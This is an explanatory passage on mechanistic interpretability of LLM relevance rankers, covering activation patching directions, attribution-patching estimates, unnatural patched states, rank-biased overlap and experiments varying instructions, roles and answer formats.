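The patches so far copy clean values into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Researchers can also copy corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, and measure how much of the "yes" disappears. The two methods are not mirror images, as a pair of small circuits shows.

Suppose head A responds when a passage names the right city, head B responds when it contains a measurement, and both respond only in the clean run. A later component could output "yes" only when both heads respond, or whenever either one does.

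| Patch on head A alone | "Yes" needs A and B | "Yes" needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Still "no", because B is missing | Changes to "yes" |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Changes to "no" | Still "yes", because B remains |

Restoring head A's clean value in a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether that value is sufficient to bring back the answer. In the AND model it isn't, because the answer also requires B, so restoring one head at a time finds neither head. Corrupting A in a clean run tests whether its clean value is necessary to keep the answer. In the OR model it isn't, because B alone is enough, so corrupting one head at a time finds neither head. An experimenter who used only one direction could miss both heads in one of the two models.

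"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the corrupted run still contains the query and the instruction, which the patched head relies on. A late component can be sufficient because it summarises everything before it. In an example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron brings back the answer, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

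For a single component, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two directions differ by an interaction term:

interaction = loss from corrupting − gain from restoring

In the invented example, restoring the clean value raised the difference by 2.1. If inserting the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the difference from 4.0 to 3.1, the loss is 0.9, and the interaction, which is the loss minus the gain, is −1.2. Dividing each effect by the gap gives the component a score of 0.35 for restoring the clean value and 0.15 for inserting the corrupted one. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is clean, as in the OR circuit, and a positive one means that it matters more, as in the AND circuit.

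GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds. Restoring L9H9, a head that copies the correct name to the answer, produced a gain of 2.575, the largest of any head, but corrupting it produced a drop of only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Nine other heads, most of which help detect the repeated name, ranked in the top 26 when corrupted. Restoring them had almost no effect, and only one of them ranked in the top 26 when restored.

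The size of the interaction has an upper bound:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

The first two factors are the distances between the clean and corrupted values, and the third measures how nonlinear the later layers' response is. Similar prompts therefore give similar results in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two orderings of heads was 0.996 when the prompts differed in one singular or plural noun, and 0.919 when two names swapped places. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt contained three different names. The same three-name comparison in GPT-2 medium gave 0.15.

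Replacing a whole document is a far larger change than any of these. Liu and colleagues patch only in the restoring direction, and inserting corrupted values into clean runs could rank the heads quite differently. They later remove groups of heads, which tests necessity, but they choose most of those groups by their restoring scores. Both steps could miss a head that is necessary but never sufficient alone. Corrupting or removing heads can also miss important ones, because backup components can take over for them.

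### Counting the runs

An experimenter needs one patched run for every combination of component, position and prompt pair. For Llama's 1,024 heads at one position and 100 prompt pairs, that is the 102,400 runs given earlier. The 100 clean and 100 corrupted runs raise the total to 102,600, if the software saves their results for reuse. Testing all four choices of position takes 409,800 runs, and testing one position in both directions takes 205,000.

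At ten runs a second, the first of these experiments takes just under three hours. Searching for AND and OR circuits would take much longer because the 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Restoring each pair on 100 prompts would take about two months at the same speed, not counting groups of three. Patching whole layers is much faster, taking 25,800 runs to cover the attention and MLP outputs of 32 layers at four positions.

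*Attribution patching* replaces the patched runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference would change if a value moved slightly:

estimated change in LD = (clean value − corrupted value) · gradient in the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For each pair, one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass (the calculation that yields the gradients) cover every component and position. 100 pairs therefore take 200 forward and 100 backward passes instead of more than 100,000 runs. Dividing the estimate by the gap gives an approximate indirect effect.

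The estimate assumes that the response changes linearly from the corrupted value to the clean one, but attention often violates this assumption. Suppose that an attention weight follows the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and that a patch would move s from −5 to 5. The weight would rise from 0.007 to 0.993, but the estimate predicts a rise of only 0.066 because the function is nearly flat at s = −5. The head would therefore seem to have almost no effect, even though the patch switches it on completely.

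AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as one of two main causes of missed components and corrects it by recomputing the softmax exactly. The other cause is that a component's large positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either can hide the component. Randomly dropping some terms from the backward pass makes such components easier to find. To check for components that are still missed, the paper proposes patching random groups of those with low estimates and measuring each group's effect.

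A second approach, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the gradient by using coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the components that produced it. ("Relevance" here means a contribution to the output, not the relevance of a document.) Its rules treat some awkward parts of the calculation, such as the rescaling in layer normalisation, as constants. The number of passes stays the same. The paper compares both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. The table gives the correlations for four of the paper's eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

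| Patched value | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Attention output | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| MLP output | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

RelP is much better on MLPs in the GPT-2 models, where attribution patching is sometimes useless. The last column, for Qwen2-7B, matters most for relevance because that model is the closest in size to those Liu and colleagues study. RelP's correlation of 0.569 for attention outputs in Qwen2-7B means it accounts for about a third of the variation in the real effects. The name prompts also differ far less than two documents do, which favours a linear estimate. Attribution scores correlate only weakly with causal effects in language models that act as judges.

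Both methods are better suited to choosing candidates for patching than to reporting results. An experimenter could estimate the effects of all 1,024 heads, patch the top 50 in 5,000 runs, and then patch random groups of the others to check for heads that the estimates missed.

### States the model never produces

A patched run combines parts of two computations. A head's output from processing a passage on average snowfall enters a stream that otherwise contains information about airport closures, a combination that ordinary prompts might not produce. If later layers respond to it unusually, the indirect effect measures that response rather than the model's normal method of judging relevance.

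Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that unnatural states are hard to avoid when a patch replaces part of a vector. If a model's normal values fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The same happens for nearly every other shape. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural states in real models.

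If an unnatural state differs from normal states only in directions that later layers ignore, the difference doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. They call a divergence pernicious when the patch activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway happens to produce the answer the experimenter expected.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already built an example with three hidden units. Their network receives a number x, sets the units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0. Suppose x = 1, and values from a run with x = 5 are patched in only along the direction that combines the first two units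 equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output expected for x = 5, even though the third unit still holds 1. The patch produced it by using the difference between the runs in the first unit to change the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model has to track which of two names came first, and an MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no part in this. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping values along it changes the answer in the intended way. Their two prompts have the same correct answer, which left no useful gap to divide by, so they measured the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original size. Swapping the MLP's entire activation gave −8 per cent, meaning the model did slightly better. Swapping a single trained direction within it gave 46.7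 per cent, but only 13.5 per cent remained once they removed the part of that direction with no connection to the output. The same removal reduced the effect of a direction trained in the residual stream only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their best argument is that the test also rejects the right answer. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal in the three-unit network. But part of its direction lies in the space that has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that real representations routinely extend into directions that have no effect on the next layer, and that finding such a direction is a discovery about the network's geometry. The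 trained MLP directions changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure.

The second objection is less convincing. Several components often share a signal, so one can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own, and Makelov and colleagues chose a continuous measure for that reason. The first objection shows that removing the unconnected part cannot serve as a general test, but it doesn't account for the contrast between −8 and 46.7 per cent. A direction that has a large effect only when separated from the rest of its MLP is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

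This dispute concerns directions found by an optimiser. Liu and colleagues copy complete outputs and train nothing, and in the GPT-2 case the complete patch gave no sign of the misleading effect. Their experiment is therefore less exposed to this problem, though it still mixes activations from two runs.

Liu and Chen tested how often the problem occurs by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successes with trained directions depended on the pathways. In the unmodified models, no successful patch of a complete residual-stream vector depended on neurons outside their normal range. Among the other methods, the exception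 occurred in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the optimiser from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30 per cent of its remaining successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons.

Their results also count against a simple safeguard in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score chatbot replies. The library flags patched values that lie far from the distribution of normal values, and labels a flagged value pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a real mechanism can also have a large effect from an unusual state. In the planted models, some common distance measures did worse than chance on the pronoun task, because patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to normal values than genuine patches did.

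The reassuring figure for complete patches also has limits. In the planted models, Liu and Chen's check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The check covered MLP neurons at the last token but no pathways through attention. In a small trial with an instruction-tuned model, it flagged 1 of 599 successful patches, though the prompts were plain text without a chat template. The prompts in the main tests also differed by a single word, so swapping a whole document, which changes far more of the model's state, could produce abnormal combinations more often.

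## Reading the effects by layer and token position

Liu and colleagues patch whole layers before single heads. In each of Llama's 32 layers, they restore the attention output and the MLP output separately at four groups of positions: the document, the query, the instruction and the last token. This yields 256 indirect effects for each prompt format, each averaged over 100 MS MARCO queries. In a plot of these effects by layer and position, the high values run roughly along a diagonal, from the document in the first layers to the last token in the second half of the model.

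They interpret the diagonal as a sign that the model processes relevance progressively. But part of the diagonal would appear in any model that answers correctly, because the two pointwise prompts differ only in the document and the answer comes only from the last token. The most informative results are those that this setup doesn't guarantee.

The numbers come from the April 2025 version of the study, which later appeared in ACM Transactions on Information Systems (volume 44, issue 2, 2026). IR Anthology, a bibliography of search research, lists Haozhe Duan as an additional author on the journal version.

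### The diagonal

At the document positions, the early MLPs have the largest effects. On pairwise prompts, restoring the output of the layer 0 MLP at every document token gives an indirect effect of 0.64. At the query and instruction positions, the middle layers matter more, particularly on pairwise prompts, and attention outputs have larger effects than MLP outputs. Liu and colleagues group the query with the document when describing the early layers and with the instruction when describing the middle layers, so the query probably has effects in both sets of layers.

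From layer 15 onwards, halfway through the model, the effects at all three groups approach zero, while those at the last token begin to rise. Restoring layer 15's attention output at the last token gives an effect of 0.35 on pointwise prompts. On pairwise prompts, layer 15 has the highest attention effect at the last token.

Liu and colleagues suggest that MLPs mainly capture information from individual tokens, while attention copies and combines information across positions. They conjecture that the early MLPs store knowledge about the document's content, and that the last token starts to receive information from earlier positions at layer 15. The patching results support the conjecture about the last token better than the one about the early MLPs. A large attention effect at the last token means that useful information arrives there, but a large MLP effect at the document tokens could reflect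 many kinds of information, even just which words are present.

The two headline figures, 0.64 and 0.35, add up to nearly 1 only by coincidence. They come from different prompt formats, and components along the same route can each restore the same part of the answer.

### Another dataset and two other models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 queries from Natural Questions and found very similar curves for every component and position. They conclude that the mechanism may not depend on the data. However, the two datasets are similar, since both pair search questions with passages, and they built the prompts and negatives the same way for each. The replication mainly shows that the depth of the effects in Llama isn't due to one particular sample of queries.

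Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 also showed a progression from the document to the last token, and their pointwise and pairwise results were similar to each other. Unlike in Llama, the attention output of layer 0 had a high effect at the document positions, alongside the MLP output. The effects at the query positions were also lower than in Llama. If less information passes through the query's tokens, more of it must reach the last token some other way, perhaps directly from the document or through the instruction.

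Early attention also has an effect in some models during factual recall. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced recall in four models and found the main early effect in the MLPs of all four. Early attention also contributed, but less, in Qwen and in Dream, which was initialized from Qwen's weights. The early attention effect may therefore be characteristic of the Qwen family, though that would not explain why Mistral has it too.

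Liu and colleagues judge all these similarities from the curves. They calculate a similarity score only for the comparison between pointwise and pairwise prompts.

### Rank-biased overlap

For that comparison, they rank the 32 layers by indirect effect in each format and measure how well the two rankings agree. They do this separately for attention and MLP outputs at each of the four groups, which gives eight comparisons. They measure agreement with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010) to compare lists whose first few entries matter most, such as the results of two search engines.

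Let A(d) be the share of the first d entries that the two lists have in common. The definition in Corsi and Urbano (2024), *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, is equivalent to

RBO = (1 − p) · [A(1) + p · A(2) + p² · A(3) + …]

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Liu and colleagues set p to 0.7, which gives the first three depths weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147, and all depths beyond the tenth less than 3 per cent of the weight combined.

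For attention, RBO was above 0.5 at the query, the instruction and the last token, but not at the document. For MLPs, it was nearly 0.8 at the last token and lower elsewhere. Liu and colleagues consider this similarity significant and infer that the model uses a universal mechanism to assess relevance in both formats.

Whether 0.5 is high is hard to say without a point of comparison. Mark Dragnev, in a student research poster at Delft University of Technology, identifies the lack of a reference value as a general difficulty with the measure. For 32 layers and p = 0.7, some reference values follow from the formula:

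| Relation between the two rankings | RBO |
|---|---|
| Unrelated random orders (average) | 0.10 |
| Same first layer, otherwise as different as possible | 0.52 |
| Same first layer, the rest in random order (average) | 0.58 |
| Same first two layers in order, otherwise as different as possible | 0.73 |
| Same first three layers in order, otherwise as different as possible | 0.84 |

A score above 0.5 is thus far better than chance, but a single shared top-ranked layer is enough to produce it. At the last token, attention has its highest effect at layer 15 in both formats, so an RBO slightly above 0.5 would add almost no information. The MLP score of nearly 0.8 is more substantial because it corresponds to agreement on roughly the two or three top-ranked layers.

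If Liu and colleagues computed RBO over all 32 layers, the score below 0.5 for attention at the document means that pointwise and pairwise prompts have their largest document effects in different attention layers. One possible reason is that a pairwise prompt contains two documents, and the second one's tokens can attend to the first.

For MLPs at the document, layer 0 ranks first in both formats, which guarantees a score of at least 0.52. The score is lower here than at the last token. Most of this loss must come from the layers ranked just behind layer 0, because with p = 0.7 the end of the ranking hardly affects the score. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the loss comes from disagreement towards the end of the rankings.

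Those layers may still disagree only because of sampling noise. Yu Lulu (2025), in *understand relevance*, a set of reading-group slides from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objects that RBO may be unsuitable here because the effects could differ very little. With the standard error of about 0.03 estimated earlier for 100 queries, two layers with effects of 0.05 and 0.03 could easily change places in a new sample. In the statistical tradition that Corsi and Urbano describe, such layers count as tied because the measurements are too noisy to establish their order. Most of the 32 layers are probably tied in this sense at any given position.

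RBO also ignores the size of the effects. Suppose the layers have the same order in both formats, but the three strongest effects are 0.64, 0.05 and 0.04 in one format and 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27 in the other. RBO would be 1, even though only the first format has a dominant layer. Plotting the 32 pairs of effects against each other, with confidence intervals, would better test whether the formats share a mechanism.

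### What the design guarantees

In a patching tutorial on the forum LessWrong, StefanHex studies how a GPT-2 model completes "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" with "Hart". StefanHex changed the surname to "Carroll" in a second prompt and swapped the residual stream between the two runs at each layer and position. Swapping it at the surname's token in the first layers amounts to changing the input, and swapping it at the final token in the last layers amounts to changing the prediction, so both had to change the output. The experiment was needed to show where in between the information about the surname moves to the final token, which was mostly around layer 10.

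Information about the first name moved to the surname token in about layer 4, then to the final token around layers 5 and 6. Information can only move rightwards through the prompt, but the stop at the surname could not have been predicted from that rule alone.

The same reasoning applies to Llama's relevance judgements. In the pointwise design, the query and instruction are identical in both runs, so every difference begins at the document. The model computes "yes" and "no" only from the final layer's output at the last token, so patching that layer's output at any other position must have exactly zero effect.

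| Observation in Llama | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| The information starts at the document | Yes, because nothing else in the input differs |
| The MLP of layer 0 has the largest MLP effect there | No |
| The query and instruction positions have effects | No, because the last token could read the document directly |
| The effects at earlier positions fall to zero by the final layer | Yes |
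| They are already close to zero from layer 15 | No |
| The last token matters in late layers | Yes |
| Its attention effect peaks at layer 15 | No |

A model that ignored the query and answered "yes" to any encyclopaedia-style passage would match every "yes" in the table if the relevant passages happened to have that style. The general direction of the diagonal is therefore no evidence about whether the model judges relevance.

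Meng and colleagues made the same distinction for facts such as the Space Needle's location. They called the strong effects at the prompt's last token in late layers unsurprising and presented the earlier site, at the subject's last token, as the discovery. At that earlier site, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability, compared with 1.6 for an equal window of attention outputs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also treats the late site as expected. The two diffusion models it studies, LLaDA and Dream, have no causal mask but show the same early MLP site as the two left-to-right models, so the mask alone cannot explain that site.

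Llama's early peak is less informative than the other models' peaks. The layer 0 MLP receives vectors that contain little more than the token itself and what one layer of attention has added. Restoring its output at every document position gives later layers a processed copy of nearly all the words in the clean document. The effect of 0.64 shows that they rely heavily on this copy, even though the original embeddings remain in the residual stream. It doesn't show that layer 0 has extracted the document's meaning.

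An experiment like one by Meng and colleagues could narrow this down. They restored a clean state at the subject while freezing all the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher ones kept most of theirs, which suggests that the early states mattered because later MLPs processed them. A similar test for relevance would restore layer 0 at the document and freeze the later MLPs there in their corrupted state. If the effect of 0.64 largely disappeared, layer 0 would mainly be supplying input to those MLPs. If most of the effect remained, other positions would be using the output of layer 0 with little further processing.

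### Depth and route

The depth of the main transfer to the last token is a stronger result, because the architecture permits the transfer in any layer. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applied causal tracing to GPT2-XL on prompts that required a fact about a subject and prompts that only required the rest of a stock phrase. In both cases attention moved the relevant information from early tokens to the last one, but the average layer of the transfer differed, so depth depends on the task as well as the model. Llama's attention effect peaks at layer 15 in both prompt formats, which is the best evidence in the study that the formats share part of their computation. But the formats also share the answer words, so the common part could be a general way of answering yes-or-no questions.

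The effects at the query and instruction positions show that at least some of the information passes through those positions on its way to the last token. That information could be the result of a comparison or just document content.

The order of these steps is partly predictable. If information passes from the document to the query, then to the instruction and finally to the last token, each step needs a later layer than the one before, which produces a diagonal across layers and token positions. Parallel routes don't have to produce this pattern. For example, the instruction's tokens could receive information from the document in layer 2, the query's tokens could receive it only in layer 20, and both could pass their results to the last token in layer 25. The observed order makes this arrangement unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the query's tokens pass anything to the instruction's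 tokens.

Patching tokens in groups hides which tokens in a group produce an effect. A large effect at the query could come from its final word, a punctuation mark or all its tokens together. The groups also seem to leave out the template tokens between the instruction and the last token, which could hold information as the surname's token did in GPT-2. Testing each position separately would show which tokens hold information, but the results would be harder to average because documents and queries vary in length.

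### Whether later layers still read the document

The effects fade after layer 15, but the last token may still be drawing information from the document in later layers. Liu and colleagues patch only what each layer adds to the stream, so a small effect at the document in layer 20 means only that layer 20 adds little of use there. The stream still holds what earlier layers added.

An invented case makes the difference clear. Suppose that the MLP of layer 0 writes everything useful about the document into the stream at the document's positions, and that the last token reads it only in layer 25. Patching at the document positions would give these effects:

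| Layer | Patching that layer's MLP output | Patching the whole stream after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

Patching the whole residual stream shows where information from the document is transferred, whereas patching only the MLP outputs makes the document seem to stop mattering after the first layer. Patching the whole stream cannot identify which component is responsible for the transfer, however, as the tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) cautions. StefanHex patched the whole stream in GPT-2. After layer 7, patching the first name had no effect at any position before the final token, which shows that GPT-2 had finished reading the name from those positions.

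In Llama, attention peaks at layer 15, so much of the transfer probably happens there. But the last token also has effects in later layers, and some of these could come from information still arriving from the document, query or instruction. Patching the residual stream after each of the 32 layers at all four token groups would take 12,800 runs on 100 prompt pairs, half as many as Liu and colleagues used in their layer experiment for one format. If the effect at the document dropped sharply after layer 15, the claim that the earlier positions have passed on their information by then would have much stronger support.

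### Reversing the segments

Liu and colleagues' prompt gives the document first, then the query, then the instruction. One of their later experiments confirms that the document precedes the query, because it patches attention from query tokens to document tokens, which the causal mask allows only in that order. Other orders are equally usable, and for each one the mask determines in advance which token positions can show an effect when only the document changes.

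| Order of the prompt | Groups that can show an effect | Where the model can match document and query |
|---|---|---|
| Document, query, instruction | Document, query, instruction, last token | From the query onwards |
| Query, document, instruction | Document, instruction, last token | From the document onwards |
| Instruction, query, document | Document, last token | From the document onwards |

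In the third order, which Qwen's reranker uses, the diagonal would shrink to two groups and the middle band at the instruction would disappear, even though the model still has to follow the instruction to answer correctly. If the model judged relevance equally well in that order, the band in the original prompt would seem to come from the layout, with the instruction's tokens serving as a convenient place to store information about the document.

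Changing the order would also test the depth of the transfer. With the query first, effects at the document should last into deeper layers than in the original prompt, because the model can start comparing the two at the document. Blocking attention between query and document nearly destroyed accuracy in the experiment on image and text rerankers, which gives some reason to expect this. If the attention peak at the last token stayed at layer 15 in all three orders, its depth would probably reflect when the model forms answers in general. If the peak moved, its depth would depend on how long the matching takes and where in the prompt it happens.

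Order also affects accuracy, so a fair comparison would use only the query–document pairs that the model judges correctly in every order. Otherwise, the peak could shift because the model made more errors in one order.

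## How instructions and answer formats enter the judgement

Liu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers bring in the instruction, because patching the instruction's tokens has the largest effects there. But both of their runs use the same instruction, so these effects show only that its tokens pass on information about the document. They reveal very little about how the model uses the instruction's content.

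They notice this limit at the query, suggesting that single heads have small effects there partly because the tokens are identical in both runs. They don't apply this reasoning to the instruction. When the same components mattered at the instruction on Natural Questions, they called this reasonable because the instruction hadn't changed. Identical wording may explain why the model gathers information at the same tokens each time, but it cannot produce an effect by itself.

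To trace the instruction's effect, an experimenter has to change the instruction while keeping the document and query fixed. The passage on Beijing's population would suit this because it is on the topic of the query about China's capital but doesn't answer the query. If the instruction came last in the prompt, the two runs would be identical up to the first changed word, so any difference between them would start in the instruction.

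### Changing only the instruction

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used this design on three simple tasks and three Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model reads "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and must give the value of one field. Changing the requested field from "glyph" to "fruit" changes the right answer from "sigma" to "orange". In another, the model must name the person who wanted to go to a certain place, and in the third it must give the first or last letter of a word. At each layer, the researchers copied the residual stream at the changed keyword from one run into the other and counted how often the answer switched.

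Patches in the early layers often switched the answer, up to a layer called the onset. After the onset, patches at the keyword hardly ever did. The onset stayed at about the same depth when the task took two steps, such as selecting a field and then returning the first letter of its value. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches at the final token began to switch the answer only after the onset.

Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the layer where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. Their patches support only the narrower claim that, by that layer, later tokens have received the information the answer needs from the keyword's position. Those later tokens could have started using it several layers earlier. The negative control, in which patches at the tokens of the listed facts never changed the answer, doesn't settle this. In the published prompts the fact tokens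 come before the keyword, so the causal mask makes their vectors identical in both runs and patching them can't change the answer.

Patches at the final token never switched the answer as often as patches at the keyword did. This is odd because copying the last layer's output at the position from which the model answers must reproduce the other run's answer. The patched token may have been slightly before that position, or the patches may have stopped short of the last layer's output.

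These are lookup tasks on short texts, and none requires comparing a document with a query. The design would work for relevance if researchers chose passages that meet one criterion but not another, like the one on Beijing's population.

### Changing the assistant's role

The closest experiment on relevance varies how the prompt describes the assistant. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues begin each prompt with a role, such as "You are a capable search assistant that can rank passages accurately", followed by the document, the query and then the instruction. Each role combines an adjective, a modal verb ("can", "will" or "shall") and an adverb. Ten positive adjectives (such as "capable") and ten positive adverbs ("accurately") make 300 positive roles, and the same number of negative words (such as "unreliable" and "wrongly") make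 300 negative ones. All the roles have the same number of tokens.

The wording of the role in a prompt can greatly affect ranking quality. On the 2019 TREC queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 0.094 and 0.555 in nDCG@10 with negative roles, while positive roles gave more consistent results. BM25 scores about 0.51 on these queries. A score near 0.09 suggests that the model was pushing relevant passages down the list, consistent with the instruction to "rank passages wrongly". With pointwise prompts, positive roles did better than no role, and negative roles did worse. With pairwise prompts, the two groups overlapped, and some negative roles did better than no role.

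Wang and colleagues patched the residual stream at the input to each layer, using ten pairs of roles and 100 MS MARCO queries. The clean and corrupted runs have the same query and document, but the clean run uses the positive role and the corrupted run uses the negative one. Half the pointwise prompts contain a relevant document, for which the expected answer changes from "yes" to "no", and half contain an irrelevant one, for which it changes from "no" to "yes". Including both kinds of document guards against patches that merely favour "yes", a safeguard the document swap lacks.

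In the lower layers, the information was at the role's tokens. In the middle layers, patches at the instruction's tokens had a moderate effect, and in the higher layers the effect moved to the last token. Patches at the query and document had almost no effect. As with the document swap, the design guarantees that the path starts at the role's tokens and ends at the last token, but not that it passes through the instruction.

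The near-zero effects at the query and document are easy to misread. Suppose that r is the evidence for relevance, 3 for a relevant document and −3 for an irrelevant one, and that s is 1 under a positive role and −1 under a negative one. Let the logit difference be

LD = s × r

A relevant document then gives 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Restoring s recovers the whole gap. Restoring r recovers nothing, because r is 3 in both runs, even though the model cannot answer without it. The result therefore suggests that the role changes what the model does with the evidence more than how it processes the text, not that the model ignores the document. Information about the role could have reached the document's tokens, since they come after it, but restoring their clean states didn't bring back the answer. This isn't conclusive, because the negative role could still affect the instruction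 and the last token directly.

Reordering the prompt changed little. Swapping the document and query made almost no difference. Placing the role just before the instruction made the role and instruction interact slightly earlier, and a weak effect persisted into higher layers. In that order, the document and query come before the role, so the causal mask guarantees that patching at their positions has no effect.

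Wang and colleagues also patched the words of the role separately. The adverb had the largest effect, the adjective a smaller one and the modal verb very little. They suggest that the adjective describes the assistant's ability, while the adverb guides how it does the task. Word order may also contribute, because the adverb's token can take in information from the adjective but not the reverse. The modal verb's small effect is unsurprising, since positive and negative roles use the same three modal verbs.

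An adverb such as "wrongly" is close to an instruction, and the researchers concede that role and instruction are hard to separate. The experiment may have traced the effect of a command to answer wrongly more than the effect of an identity. It also leaves the actual instruction unchanged, so the effects at the instruction's tokens again reflect only what those tokens received, this time from the role.

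Patching single components had small effects. Patching a layer's attention output restored between −0.2 and 0.2 of the gap, and patching MLP outputs changed little. Among heads, the highest values were 0.124 for L14H24 and 0.091 for L13H23, both at the last token. The highest value at the role's tokens was 0.056, for L3H24, and the highest at the instruction was 0.046, for L11H15. L14H24 is one layer below the attention peak that Liu and colleagues found with document swaps, so information about the role and about the document may reach the last token at similar depths.

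For each part of the prompt, Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top ten heads with average values. When the model reranked BM25's top ten passages for the 2019 TREC queries, replacing the heads chosen at the last token generally had the largest effect. Replacing those chosen at the query and document had little effect, so they serve as a rough control. Removing even one head sometimes had a large effect, especially under negative roles.

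The results for single judgements were less clear. Before any heads were removed, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.790 under positive roles and 0.393 under negative ones. Removing heads mostly lowered the probability under negative roles but sometimes raised it slightly under positive ones, and most of the change came from irrelevant documents. Heads at the last token may also help produce the answer whatever the role, so the effect of removing them doesn't show that they are specific to the role.

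Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same overall path. In Mistral, the role and instruction interacted earlier and for longer. In Qwen, the transition began only around layer 20 of 28, later than in Llama, which has 32 layers. The pattern in Llama was nearly the same on Natural Questions as on MS MARCO. The path seems fairly general among models of this size, though the layers at which it occurs seem to vary by model.

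### Answering with "yes" or with "document A"

The answer format is another part of the instruction. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the model to name the more relevant text as "document A" or "document B" instead of answering "yes" or "no". They report no significant differences in the earlier layers but considerable differences at the last token in later layers. They give no figures and call their conclusion tentative.

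Some of the early agreement follows from the order of the prompt. The documents and query come before the instruction, so their vectors are identical whichever answer the instruction specifies, although their effects on the final answer could still differ. It is more informative that the effects at the instruction's tokens in the middle layers apparently didn't change much either.

The late differences may also arise simply because "document A" and "document B" share their first word, so the model's choice appears only at the letter. Unless the prompt already supplies the word "document", the experimenter has to measure the answer one position later than for "yes" and "no". A full comparison would report the effects at matching positions and use answers that differ in their first token, such as "A" and "B".

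### A shared evaluator in other judging tasks

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of answer formats that covers tasks other than search relevance. In one example of the inconsistency, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar.

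They studied this model and its 27-billion-parameter version, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The five tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how positive a review is, and how good a chatbot's response is. For each task, one prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and another asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No".

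Their method, *position-aware edge attribution patching*, is a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components. For a connection within one token's stream, the score is

(clean output of the sender − its corrupted output) · gradient at the receiver

Both prompts in a pair have the same format and differ only in the text being judged. The gradient measures the effect on the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability. For a connection between tokens, the researchers also multiply the score by the attention weight linking the two positions. The connections with the highest scores form a circuit.

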